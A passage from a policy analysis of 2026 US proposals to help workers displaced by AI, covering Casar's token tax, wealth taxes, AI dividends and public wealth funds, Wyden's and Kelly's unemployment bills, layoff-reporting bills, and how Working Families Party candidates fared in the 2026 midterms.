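The Supreme Court may be a bigger obstacle to a wealth tax than tax avoidance. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, with an exception for income taxes. If a wealth tax is direct, West Virginia, with about half a percent of the country's people, would owe about $2.7 billion a year no matter how few of its residents had $50 million, which would make the tax impractical. Supporters argue that the founders meant "direct" to cover little more than head taxes and taxes on land. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a tax on undistributed foreign profits but expressly declined to rule on taxes on wealth. Four of the nine justices expressed views suggesting they would be hostile to one. The government could spend years building a jobs program with this money and then lose the case.

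### Casar's token tax

Casar's bill would avoid that constitutional problem by taxing sales. AI companies charge their business customers by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. According to PolicyRisk, a company would owe 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including some deals with related companies, whichever is larger. These are the lowest rates, which would apply at the current unemployment rate.

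A company that charges full price for everything always owes more under the revenue calculation. The token calculation can be higher when a company gives AI away. If its models process $1 billion worth of tokens but it earns only $200 million from them, it owes $20 million on the tokens instead of $6 million on the revenue. Casar said in The New York Times' *The AI Token Tax* that having two measures also stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining the token.

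Open-weight models are harder to tax because anyone can download one and run it without buying anything from its developer. According to Rep. Greg Casar, the company using such a model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax agency would have to work out why a firm used AI, and a firm that stopped hiring beginners could say it had adopted the model to improve its service. If the tax rates rose much, more firms would have a reason to switch to open-weight models.

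AI company sales give a rough idea of how much the bill would raise. The research firm Exponential View estimates that AI companies took in $110 billion in the 12 months to about mid-2026, and that by the end of that period they were selling at a rate of $175 billion a year, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Three percent of $175 billion is $5.25 billion. The real figure could be lower, because the bill covers only some companies and exempts some research and nonprofit uses, or higher, because of free services and continued growth.

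At the gross cost of $81,000 per job, $5.25 billion would pay for about 65,000 jobs. Casar's jobs could be cheaper, since one at 30 hours a week and $15 an hour would cost about $43,000 with the same allowances for benefits and materials. The money would then pay for about 120,000 jobs. Either number is less than 2 percent of the unemployed. The bill would also let up to a fifth of the money go to training instead of jobs.

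The tax rates would rise with unemployment, but even high rates wouldn't pay for a large program unless AI sales grew substantially. Funding 1.5 million jobs at $25 an hour would require a tax of 69 percent on current AI sales. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told readers his company would willingly pay 10 percent on the AI it uses. That rate across the industry would fund about 216,000 jobs.

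AI sales would presumably be far larger if AI had replaced millions of workers. But firms replace people with AI because it is cheaper, and the tax is a share of that lower price. Suppose an insurer spends $5,000 a year on AI services to replace a claims processor who cost it $80,000. The tax would collect $150, so it would take 540 such replacements to fund one $81,000 public job. If the AI services cost $40,000 a year, it would take 68.

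The same example weakens another of Casar's arguments. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) says the tax would offset the advantage companies get from automating, because they pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI. But the insurer would save nearly $4,800 in payroll tax by replacing a processor paid $30 an hour, so an extra $150 in tax won't change its decision.

Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that an AI tax has two conflicting aims. It is meant to discourage companies from using AI and to raise money from that use, but a tax that raises a lot probably isn't discouraging them much. They also object that a token tax falls on useful and wasteful AI alike, and that businesses would pass it on through the prices of ordinary goods. According to PYMNTS, the economist Pascual Restrepo made a similar point about taxes on computing power, which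 would also slow drug discovery and weather forecasting and could push AI development abroad.

Casar accepts that the tax may slow AI down and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", since workers would have more time to adapt. He also refuses to join a "race to the bottom" with China in which workers in both countries lose. Objections to the tax matter little at 3 percent, because such a small price increase is unlikely to stop a hospital from using AI to look for new drugs or an insurer from using it to process claims. They become serious at the higher rates that a large jobs program would need.

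Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital, such as profits and gains on shares, because much of the money from AI is likely to end up there. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy supports this approach. The Tax Foundation also prefers taxing profits to singling out AI investment. Casar counters that employers could lay people off long before AI companies make a profit. That is a good reason not to rely on AI companies' profits alone, but the firms that replace workers also have profits that could be taxed.

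Rapid AI growth could also add up to $216 billion to federal revenue from existing taxes in 2030, about 40 times the token tax's likely starting yield, according to a projection in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026). The gain would be smaller if the growth went mainly to investors, because the government taxes their income more lightly than wages.

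### The other promises

Revenue from any tax on the rich would have to fund the rest of the Guarantee as well as the jobs program. Warren and colleagues say their wealth tax could pay for childcare, millions of new homes, a larger child tax credit, paid family leave, free community college and Medicare from age 55. Three of these overlap with the Guarantee, but none is a jobs program. According to Common Dreams, Warren has also named a jobs guarantee, universal health care and better unemployment benefits as uses for taxes on AI.

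If the party means single-payer insurance, as NOTUS reported, health care is by far the biggest item. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that several versions of single-payer would add $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion to federal health spending in 2030. Warren's bill would raise the top wealth tax rate to 6 percent if Congress passed Medicare for All. By Saez and Zucman's method, the tax would then raise just under $800 billion in 2030. That would cover about half of the lowest estimate and leave nothing for jobs.

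Single-payer would replace the premiums that workers and employers pay now, so the country might not spend more on health care. It would also save the jobs program most of the $12,000 per person listed for benefits in the table. But the government would have to collect the money that now goes to insurers, and it could hardly do that without taxing people with well under $50 million.

Americans for Tax Fairness' *ATF Releases Bold Policy Agenda to Tax The Rich* (2026) describes a broader package of taxes on the wealthy and large corporations that would raise more than $10 trillion over ten years. If that estimate is right, the package would raise about $1 trillion a year, enough to fund 10 million jobs with $340 billion left over, but not enough to cover single-payer health care as well. Congress could borrow the rest, but Gordon and Patel note that federal debt is already on course to grow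 from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent by 2056.

Julie Gonzales, the Colorado Senate candidate, answered doubts about whether a billionaire tax would be enough by pointing to spending on wars and immigration enforcement. She told The New Republic that the real question was whether Democrats were strong enough to "spend that money in different ways". This fairly answers the claim that the country can't afford a jobs program at all, since $99 billion a year is well within what Congress spends on other priorities, but it doesn't show that the money would cover the whole platform. The 2025 budget law gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion to spend over roughly four years, which would pay for about 230,000 jobs a year if Congress moved all of it to the jobs program.

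## Other proposals for workers who lose jobs to AI

Most rival plans from 2026 would give displaced workers cash, longer unemployment benefits or training instead of a public job. Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill on unemployment insurance would probably do the most for someone laid off in an ordinary year. Cash dividends would do little for that person now but would make more sense if AI took over most paid work. None of the plans had become law by early December 2026.

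### Cash dividends and public wealth funds

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend" on 20 April 2026, the same day the Working Families Party's members adopted the Guarantee. The federal government would start making direct payments if AI did enough damage to the job market. According to ForkLog's *US Proposal for 'AI Dividends' to Citizens*, the triggers are a prolonged fall in employment, falling wages in particular sectors, and productivity gains from AI that don't create new jobs.

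With an automatic trigger, Congress would not have to agree on a relief bill during a crisis. But overall employment has been a poor guide to AI's effects so far, and researchers disagree on whether AI has affected pay.

Accounts of the plan also differ on who would get the money. *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* describes payments to people whose jobs AI has replaced, but also quotes a memo in which Bores promises Americans "a direct stake in the wealth generated by AI", which seems to mean everyone. Paying $10,000 a year to 1.5 million displaced workers would cost $15 billion a year, while paying it to every adult would cost about $2.7 trillion.

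Bores' plan was a campaign proposal, not a bill. It would raise money from a "modest" token tax, public shares in leading AI companies, and tax changes that make it less attractive to invest in AI that reduces work, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). A token tax that raised $5 billion a year, roughly what Representative Greg Casar's would raise at mid-2026 sales, would provide less than $20 per adult, so a dividend for everyone would depend mostly on the shares.

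The same month, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces, Mother Jones reported. The fund would need no trigger, because people would own part of it whether or not they lost a job. It would also help OpenAI, because voters who owned AI shares would have a reason to oppose taxes or rules that made those shares less valuable.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much more aggressive version in a June bill. According to Roll Call (2026), companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their equity, in shares rather than money. Companies with other lines of business would first have to separate them from AI, so that the public got a stake only in the AI part. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that seven commissioners, nominated by the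 president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. It would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly as cash to the public and partly for purposes such as health care and housing.

For every $1 trillion that AI companies were worth, the fund would hold $500 billion and pay out $25 billion a year, or about $73 per American. The headline of Morales (2026), *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, mentions dividends of $1,000. Paying everyone that much each year would require AI companies worth nearly $14 trillion in total, even if the fund spent nothing on health care or housing.

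Sanders's model is Alaska's oil fund, which holds more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The payment is small for a fund that holds about $120,000 per Alaskan because legislators now use most of the yearly withdrawal for the state budget. Congress would also be tempted to use a national fund's money for the federal budget.

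The bill had no cosponsors three months after Sanders introduced it, but Newsday notes that President Trump and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both shown interest in a public stake in AI. Morales reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported a public stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. The term usually means giving people assets or better pay instead of taxing and redistributing income later.

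### Longer unemployment benefits

Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft bill on 23 October to strengthen the unemployment insurance that states already run. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) lists the cosponsors as Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren, who also signed the Guarantee.

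Most of the Senate Finance Committee's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) is unrelated to AI. The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. Weekly payments would be at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum that could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

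The changes would matter most in states with the least generous benefits. When unemployment is low, Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in all. Under the changes, a Floridian who lost a job that paid $1,200 a week would get roughly $900 a week for 26 weeks, or about $23,400.

A new bill would let people collect unemployment benefits for up to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. At that rate, more than 14 million people in today's labor force would be out of work, over twice as many as in November. National unemployment has reached that level in only four periods since the Second World War. If AI keeps reducing hiring without causing mass layoffs, the 52-week provision may never take effect.

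Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, estimated that the very long extensions of unemployment benefits after the 2008 financial crisis raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 to 0.5 of a percentage point. Economists have long worried that longer benefits give people less reason to take a job, but at least half of this increase came from people who kept looking for work when they would otherwise have given up.

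Wyden's jobseeker's allowance might help people the current system doesn't cover. The committee says it would ensure that "no one falls through the cracks", including gig workers. The allowance in an earlier version of the bill also covered people looking for their first job, according to Senator Bennet's office (2025), and started at $250 a week, according to BillTrack50. If Wyden kept those terms, a new graduate with no work history could get $6,500 over 26 weeks.

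The Transition Wages program, the part aimed directly at AI, would support displaced workers while they retrain. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support and, citing other coverage, income support for up to two years. The bill would also add a pilot scholarship program.

Congress tried something similar with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. The Labor Department investigated whether a group of workers had lost their jobs to imports or offshoring, and those who qualified could get income support while they trained. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with similar workers whose cases went to strict ones. Those who qualified earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the advantage had faded by the end. But Congress let the program lapse in 2022. Job losses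 from AI would also be harder to investigate than those from trade, because imports leave customs records, while an insurer that uses AI to process claims may have cut jobs for several reasons.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by calling for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". Most of Wyden's bill would also help people regardless of why they lost their jobs, so it would probably reach more people than Transition Wages would.

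Wyden would put an excise tax on companies that operate data centers to help pay for worker assistance. A separate draft bill would create that tax and deny data centers several tax breaks, including research credits and faster write-offs for equipment. *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) reported an outline of this plan in August. However, states pay for regular unemployment benefits with payroll taxes on employers, so many employers would probably pay more too, which would make hiring slightly more expensive.

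Both bills were drafts in October, and Republicans controlled the committee that would have to approve them.

### Training and paid work experience

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies and spend the money on training, paid work experience and unemployment benefits. Kelly introduced it without cosponsors on 24 September, a year after first proposing the idea. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time.

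Kelly's bill is closer to a jobs program than the other plans in this group. It would offer grants for "paid service-to-career pathways" into work that depends on human judgment, trust or physical presence. A graduate might spend a year helping teachers in a school and leave with a credential. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that such jobs could give young people shut out of jobs by AI the work experience they lack. His comments appear in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office.

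This fits the evidence on beginners better than retraining for laid-off workers alone. But national service usually pays a living allowance well below a normal salary, so it would suit a 23-year-old better than someone with a mortgage. The $30 billion also has other uses, including support for small businesses and, according to *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026), power and water infrastructure. At the gross cost of $81,000 per job estimated earlier, the whole sum would pay for 370,000 jobs for one year.

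Kelly would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's previous wages for 26 weeks. That is close to Wyden's standard, so Democrats seem to agree on this point even though they have no common plan.

Kelly would tax digital advertising, AI use, and the "excess profits" of AI companies. Advertising has little to do with job losses from AI, but it brings in more than $250 billion a year in the United States and is fairly easy to measure. AI use is much harder to tax. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" by the unit and defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes is several pages of text, while a short video can take up 5 megabytes, or 500 units. An insurer that replaced a claims department with AI-written letters might therefore owe less tax than a popular video app.

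The other risk is that workers finish training and still can't find jobs. To reduce it, Kelly would focus training on work that people will presumably still do better than machines, though nobody can be sure which jobs those will be in five years. Past training programs have tended to help workers after a year or two, but mostly where employers still wanted the skills being taught.

Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, also praised the bill, although RAISE US, the retraining nonprofit she runs, works with companies Kelly would tax.

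### Bills to count AI layoffs

Democrats and Republicans have found it easier to agree on collecting data. In June 2026, Mittal and Manning reviewed the bipartisan bills on the subject for GovAI, an AI policy research group. The best known is probably the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner introduced in the Senate in November 2025.

The Hawley–Warner bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had decided not to fill. The last number could be the most useful because layoff notices don't include it. The bill would not give workers any money, and its only direct burden on employers would be the paperwork.

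If employers had to report layoffs caused by AI, they would decide for themselves whether AI was the reason, which is a weakness of the idea. New York State already asks companies to tick a box on layoff notices if automation played a part, and almost none ticked it in the first year. A federal law could instead require employers to report facts that are easier to check, such as the number of people in each occupation and the number of vacancies closed. Researchers could then compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not.

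Better data would also make the other proposals easier to carry out. Bores's triggers depend on data about how AI has affected jobs, and he had already called in February for companies to report AI-related job changes, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). But if Congress waits for conclusive data before helping workers, those affected now will get no help.

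### One laid-off worker

The 50-year-old claims processor from the earlier example earned $30 an hour, or $1,200 a week, until losing the job at the end of August 2026. The table assumes that each proposal was already in force, that unemployment was 4 percent, and that the processor lived in a state with typical wages and benefits.

| Proposal | What the processor would get | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
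| Current law | About $600 a week for up to 26 weeks | Employers, through payroll taxes |
| Bores's AI dividend | Probably nothing yet | AI companies |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | The same stake as everyone else, size unknown | Unclear |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Up to $1,000 a year, if AI companies were worth enough | AI companies' shareholders |
| Wyden's bill | $900 a week for 26 weeks, and longer if retraining | Employers and data center operators |
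| Kelly's bill | $900 a week for 26 weeks, and perhaps a training place | Large technology companies |
| Hawley and Warner's bill | Nothing, but the employer might report the job loss | Employers, through paperwork |

Under Representative Ayanna Pressley's resolution, the processor could instead take a public job paying $25 an hour, or $1,000 for a 40-hour week. After payroll tax, the processor would get about $24 a week more than from Wyden's or Kelly's benefits, but would have to work for the money. The job would also come with health insurance, which could be worth far more than $24 a week. Even so, the job would be most attractive after the benefits ran out.

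This suggests that longer benefits and a jobs program would work better together than as alternatives. Longer benefits would keep the jobs program smaller by giving people time to find regular work, and the program would offer jobs to those who hadn't found any after 26 weeks.

### The dispute among Democrats

Bores told Fortune in September that even the questions people were asking about AI were "up for grabs", and he wanted Democrats to agree on an approach (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). Some politicians have supported both jobs and cash. Warren backs both the Guarantee and Wyden's bill. Sanders ran for president on a job guarantee in 2020, but his 2026 bill would pay dividends.

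The Working Families Party disagrees more sharply with other groups over how hard to push against the AI industry. It has recruited opponents of data centers to run for office. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank that former Senate aide Adam Jentleson founded in 2025 to move Democrats toward positions with wider appeal, opposes limiting data center construction. Mother Jones reports that Third Way, an older centrist group, has taken similar positions.

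The economic case for allowing data centers is reasonable. They bring construction work and local tax revenue. A town that blocks one doesn't protect its office workers, because companies can run the same AI from a data center in another state. Limits in many states could slow AI, but they would raise its price for hospitals and small businesses. Under Wyden's compromise, companies could keep building but would pay more tax.

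Ravi Mangla, the Working Families Party's press secretary, accuses Third Way and Searchlight of telling Democrats to avoid positions on health care and AI regulation. The accusation is only partly fair. Opposing limits on data centers is a position on AI, and Third Way has argued openly against Medicare for All for years. Searchlight published polling in 2025 that found wide support for regulating AI. The party and the centrists mostly disagree about which positions are right and which ones win elections. The party's own July poll of swing districts contains some support for each side.

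Mother Jones also reports that Searchlight has donors linked to Nvidia, whose chips are used in data centers. Those donors could gain from Searchlight's position, so its arguments deserve careful checking, but the link doesn't show that the donors chose the position. The industry has opposed Bores more directly. Axios reports that Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, paid for ads attacking him, partly because he had cosponsored New York's AI safety bill.

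The New Affordability Agenda, which the Congressional Progressive Caucus released in April, mentions AI in only one of its ten proposals, a ban on using personal data and AI to raise prices. It offers cheaper prescription drugs, double pay for overtime and two weeks of paid vacation, while the Guarantee promises health care for all, a jobs program and family leave. The agenda is also far more specific. It would cap childcare costs at 7 percent of a family's income, while the Guarantee promises only "low-cost" care.

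Of the caucus's proposals, double pay for overtime is the closest to a jobs policy. Ten hours of overtime for a warehouse worker earning $20 an hour now costs the employer $300. At double pay it would cost $400, which would make hiring a second person more attractive. It would also make buying a robot more attractive, and many salaried office workers don't qualify for overtime.

Working Families Power endorsed the caucus's agenda. So did two large unions that are not on the Guarantee's list, the Service Employees and the Communications Workers. The party was evidently willing to support a platform without a jobs program.

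### The case for jobs and the case for cash

In The American Prospect, Casar makes the simplest argument for jobs, that most Americans want "to work hard at jobs worth doing". There is some direct evidence that work has value beyond the pay. Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some of them a simple job and others the same amount of money without requiring work. The job improved mental well-being much more than the cash did, and 66 percent of those who had worked were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

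Refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so Americans might value a public job less. The gains in well-being in the Marienthal trial might also be smaller for Americans, and neither study suggests that just any job would bring these benefits.

Cash payments have a mixed record on well-being. In the largest recent American trial, which Altman helped fund, 1,000 people with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two fewer hours a week than a comparison group that got $50 a month, which is evidence against the fear that people will stop working if the government sends them money. Participants' stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the gains then faded.

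The better argument for cash is that it gives people freedom. Bores's memo says a dividend would give people room to "learn new skills, care for family, start something new". A laid-off worker with a sick parent may need money and time far more than a new job, and a jobs program would offer that person nothing unless someone else could look after the parent. Supporters of public jobs can reply that a guaranteed job also makes workers freer, because they can quit an abusive boss, but this is true only for people who are able to work.

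Cash also reaches people faster than a jobs program can. In 2020 the Treasury sent out the first pandemic payments about two weeks after Congress approved them, because it already had many people's bank details. A jobs program must first find supervisors, tools and useful work. Speed matters in a sudden crash, but so far AI has changed hiring gradually enough for Congress to plan ahead.

Whether cash payments need less paperwork than public jobs depends on who gets the cash. Paying everyone would take almost no caseworkers, but most of the money would go to people who haven't lost a job. Sending every American $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion, which could pay for roughly 5 million jobs at $25 an hour after savings. Paying only people displaced by AI would cost far less, but somebody would have to decide who qualified. Public jobs partly solve this problem without an investigation,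 because people with something better to do won't turn up for 40 hours a week. But some people who badly need help can't work those hours.

These arguments change if AI becomes able to do most work more cheaply than people can. A jobs program is easiest to defend when private employers will eventually want workers again, or when its workers produce something valuable. If an AI system could review disaster relief applications better than the claims processor, paying the processor to do it would delay help for victims, and the government would in effect be paying a benefit on condition that people spent their days at an office.

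Some public jobs would still make sense. Many parents would want a person to look after their children even if a machine could do it competently, and older people may value a visitor for the company. But a country needs only so many of these jobs, and they are unlikely to be enough for everyone out of work. Giving the rest cash would be more honest, and probably kinder, than giving them jobs the country doesn't need.

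One advantage of a wealth fund is that its shares would gain value if AI companies grew more profitable, while taxes on wages would bring in less as people lost work. The fund could also pay for a jobs program, so the debate is partly about how to raise the money.

Cash would also leave people in a weaker political position. If they lived on a dividend, they couldn't strike as workers can and would depend on politicians and courts to keep the payments coming. Bores considers a dividend urgent for a similar reason. According to Axios, he thinks it may be too late to pass one once mass job losses and concentrated wealth arrive. If he is right, Congress should acquire the shares while workers still have some bargaining power, even if it doesn't pay a dividend for years.

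## The midterm results and the next Congress

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Seven of the 15 candidates who had signed the Guarantee by mid-May had won or were leading on 6 November, when the party listed its winners. One of them, William Lawrence of Michigan, had campaigned for a national jobs program, but the party did not mention the program when it explained its victories. President Trump can veto any jobs bill, so Congress is unlikely to create a large program before 2029.

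### The 15 candidates who signed

The table relies mainly on the list of winners in Ackerman (2026), in *What happened on Tuesday*, the party's own account of the election.

| Candidate | Office | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Gonzales-Torres | House, Los Angeles | Won |
| Brad Lander | House, New York City | Won |
| William Lawrence | House, mid-Michigan | Won a Republican seat |
| Donavan McKinney | House, Detroit area | Won |
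| Chris Rabb | House, Philadelphia | Won |
| Robert White | Delegate, District of Columbia | Won |
| Randy Villegas | House, California's Central Valley | Leading on 6 November |
| Antonio Reynoso | House, New York City | Did not win; Claire Valdez took the seat |
| Graham Platner | Senate, Maine | Won the nomination, then withdrew |
| Charles Booker; Julie Gonzales | Senate, Kentucky; Senate, Colorado | Not on the party's list of winners |
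| Connie Chan; Amanda Hollowell; Mai Vang; Adrian Vitus | House, four districts | Not on the party's list of winners |

Villegas's lead probably held, because Democrats finished with 48 of California's 52 House seats, five more than before. The last six candidates in the table almost certainly lost, either in a primary or in November. The Working Families Party claimed Villegas as a winner before the count was over, so it would presumably have claimed them too if they had won.

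Five of the seven signers who won ran in heavily Democratic cities, where the primary effectively decided the winner. Only Lawrence and Villegas had to beat a sitting Republican. White will be a delegate, who can work on committees but can't vote on final passage of a bill.

Platner might have joined them in the Senate. Governor Janet Mills, whom Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer favored, dropped out before Maine's June primary, and Platner won it easily. A former girlfriend then accused Platner of sexually assaulting her in 2021. Platner denied it but left the race on 10 July after important supporters called on him to withdraw, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Maine Democrats choose new nominee to face US Sen. Susan Collins* (2026). State law gave the Democratic Party until 27 July to name a replacement. On 25 July, about 600 delegates met in Bangor and chose Troy Jackson, a logger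 and former president of the state senate who had finished third in the primary for governor.

Jackson went on to beat the Republican senator Susan Collins. He led by about five points with 68 percent of the vote counted, Stanton (2026) reported on election night in *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*. Jackson supports Medicare for All, as Platner did, but was not on the May list of the Guarantee's signers. Platner lost the seat for reasons unrelated to the platform.

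The same caution applies to the party's claim that it will send at least 16 new House members and two senators to Washington. Eight of the 18 people Ackerman names had signed the Guarantee by mid-May, including Analilia Mejia, who had been in the House since April. The other ten include both senators, Jackson and Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan. If every sitting endorser returns, the May signers will hold 24 of the 535 voting seats in the new Congress, up from 18.

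The party endorsed far more candidates for state and local office. *Our 2026 Candidates* (Working Families Party, 2026) includes people running for the Berkeley rent board and Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut, who has long resisted raising taxes on the rich. Epley reports in *California's blue tsunami also had lots of orange and purple* (2026) that more than 160 of 220 candidates affiliated with the party won in California alone. These numbers help gauge the party's strength, but they can't measure support for a platform that many of the candidates may never have mentioned.

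### What the party campaigned on

Ackerman writes that the winning message for Democrats everywhere was the Working Families Party's own agenda of lowering the cost of living, ending corporate corruption, taxing billionaires, pausing data centers and ending foreign wars. This agenda differs from the Guarantee, which doesn't mention data centers or wars. The Guarantee's promises on health care, childcare and family leave could fit under lowering the cost of living. A national jobs program fits less well, and Ackerman doesn't mention one.

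Mitchell, the party's national director, had given a similar account in a memo the night before the election, writing that voters were angry about living costs, "reckless wars", overpaid chief executives and politicians who had been bought. According to the memo, the party spent $1.3 million on digital ads for El-Sayed, with titles such as "Afloat" and "A Lot to Hide", and more than $1 million for Villegas. None of the titles suggests a jobs program. The two Villegas ads that Mitchell names were about the record of the Republican incumbent, David Valadao.

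Attacking Valadao's Medicaid vote instead of advertising the jobs program was probably good tactics. He had voted for the 2025 budget law, which cut Medicaid, and an unusually large share of the district's residents rely on Medicaid. Voters could understand that attack without explanation, but the party would have had to explain who qualifies for a jobs program and who pays for it. The party's July poll had also found that most voters in swing districts preferred candidates who avoid broad new programs. The party may have decided that the jobs plank was better for recruiting allies than for persuading voters, though it hasn't said so.

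Lawrence's campaign is the main exception. Lawrence, an organizer who helped found the Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic primary on 4 August (Nelson, 2026, *William Lawrence wins Democratic primary for Michigan's 7th Congressional District*) and faced Tom Barrett, a first-term Republican, in a district that includes Lansing. Developers had proposed several very large data centers in the area. Lawrence had opposed them almost from the start of the campaign, and in September wore a "No data centers in Mason" hat to a town hall there.

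That month Lawrence published a plan for data centers. It called for a moratorium on new ones, environmental rules, and a national jobs program to replace work lost to AI, according to *Lesson From Lansing* (Sledge, 2026). Party leaders had so far linked the jobs program to AI mostly in remarks to reporters. But the program was only one item in Lawrence's data center plan, and the headline of Ellis (2026), *Will Lawrence rolls out plan for regulating Big Tech, data centers*, mentions the regulations but not the jobs program.

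William Lawrence and Tom Barrett disagreed mainly over data centers and the war in Iran, judging by Green's *Progressive William Lawrence unseats Tom Barrett in Michigan* (2026). After the election, Lawrence claimed a mandate for change and cited voters' worries about housing, health care, rising costs and economic security, according to WJR's *From Organizer to Congressman* (2026). "Economic security" could include the fear of losing a job to AI, but it could also refer to many other financial worries.

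### The platform and the national swing

Nearly every kind of Democrat did well in 2026. Democrats won the national House vote by 14.2 points after losing it by 2.6 in 2024, a shift of almost 17 points, and took at least 260 of the 435 House seats. A candidate who flipped a narrowly Republican seat may therefore have done no better than an average Democrat would have.

A fairer test is to compare the party's candidates with other Democrats, as the table does for four of them. The figures for Florida and New York are approximate. None of the four was on the May list of signers.

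| Candidate | Result | Other Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul El-Sayed, Senate, Michigan | Won by 7 points | Michigan's Democratic House candidates together won by 9 |
| Brian Poindexter, House, Ohio | 21 points better than Kamala Harris in 2024 | House Democrats nationally did 16 points better than Harris |
| Angie Nixon, Senate, Florida | 10 points better than Harris | 16 points, as above |
| Darializa Avila Chevalier, House, New York City | 10 points better than the Democrat in 2024 | House Democrats nationally did 17 points better than in 2024 |

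Poindexter won the Ohio district by 10 points after it had voted for Trump by 11. Doing five points better than the national average is impressive, although a weak opponent or a local issue can also produce a gap of that size.

El-Sayed received almost exactly as many votes as Michigan's Democratic House candidates did in total, while the Republican, Mike Rogers, got about 71,000 more votes than his party's House candidates. That is at most a small penalty for El-Sayed, given that outside groups spent nearly $350 million on the race, by the party's count, and that Haley Stevens, who had lost the Democratic primary, endorsed Rogers.

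The other two results are better than they look. Nixon came within about three points of winning a state that Trump had won by 13, and Democrats did poorly across Florida, gaining none of its 28 House seats. Avila Chevalier won 87.5 percent of the vote with most ballots counted, in a district where the previous Democrat's 66-point margin left little room to improve. Rahman (2026) reports in *Full list of socialists who ran for office* that some democratic socialists significantly outperformed the 2024 Democratic margins in their districts, which isn't surprising in a year when the average Democrat gained 17 points.

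Lawrence's race is the most useful case because it was competitive and Lawrence had signed the Guarantee. Barrett won the seat by less than four points in 2024. By 2026, the House vote across Michigan had moved about ten points toward Democrats, so a Democrat who matched the statewide swing would have won the district by about six. Instead, the outcome depended on late-counted votes, and the Associated Press did not call the race until the afternoon of the next day (*Democrat William Lawrence wins election to U.S. House*, 2026).

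This suggests that Lawrence ran slightly behind an average Michigan Democrat, though late ballots can also widen a lead. The race may have been close because Barrett was now the incumbent, whereas the seat had been open in 2024. He was also an Army veteran who had voted to limit Trump's power to wage war on Iran, which made it harder to run against him as a Trump loyalist. Ackerman calls it the most expensive House race in the country.

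Sledge credits both the national swing and the campaign against data centers, which he thinks helped Lawrence come across as a populist rather than an extremist. That is plausible, since some Democrats had feared that someone with Lawrence's background could not win such an evenly divided district, and the result might have been worse without the data center issue. But the statewide comparison gives no sign that opposing data centers won votes beyond what other Democrats got. It also can't isolate the effect of the jobs program, which came last in the plan.

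Bob Brooks, the firefighter the party endorsed in Pennsylvania, offers a better comparison. Ackerman reports that Brooks won by more than any other candidate in the state's swing districts. Those candidates all ran in the same state on the same day, and three of their Republican opponents had won by less than two points in 2024. However, Trump had carried Brooks's district by a smaller margin than two of the others, so Brooks probably started with more potential supporters. Democrats gained four seats in Pennsylvania, and the Working Families Party lists only Brooks among its new members.

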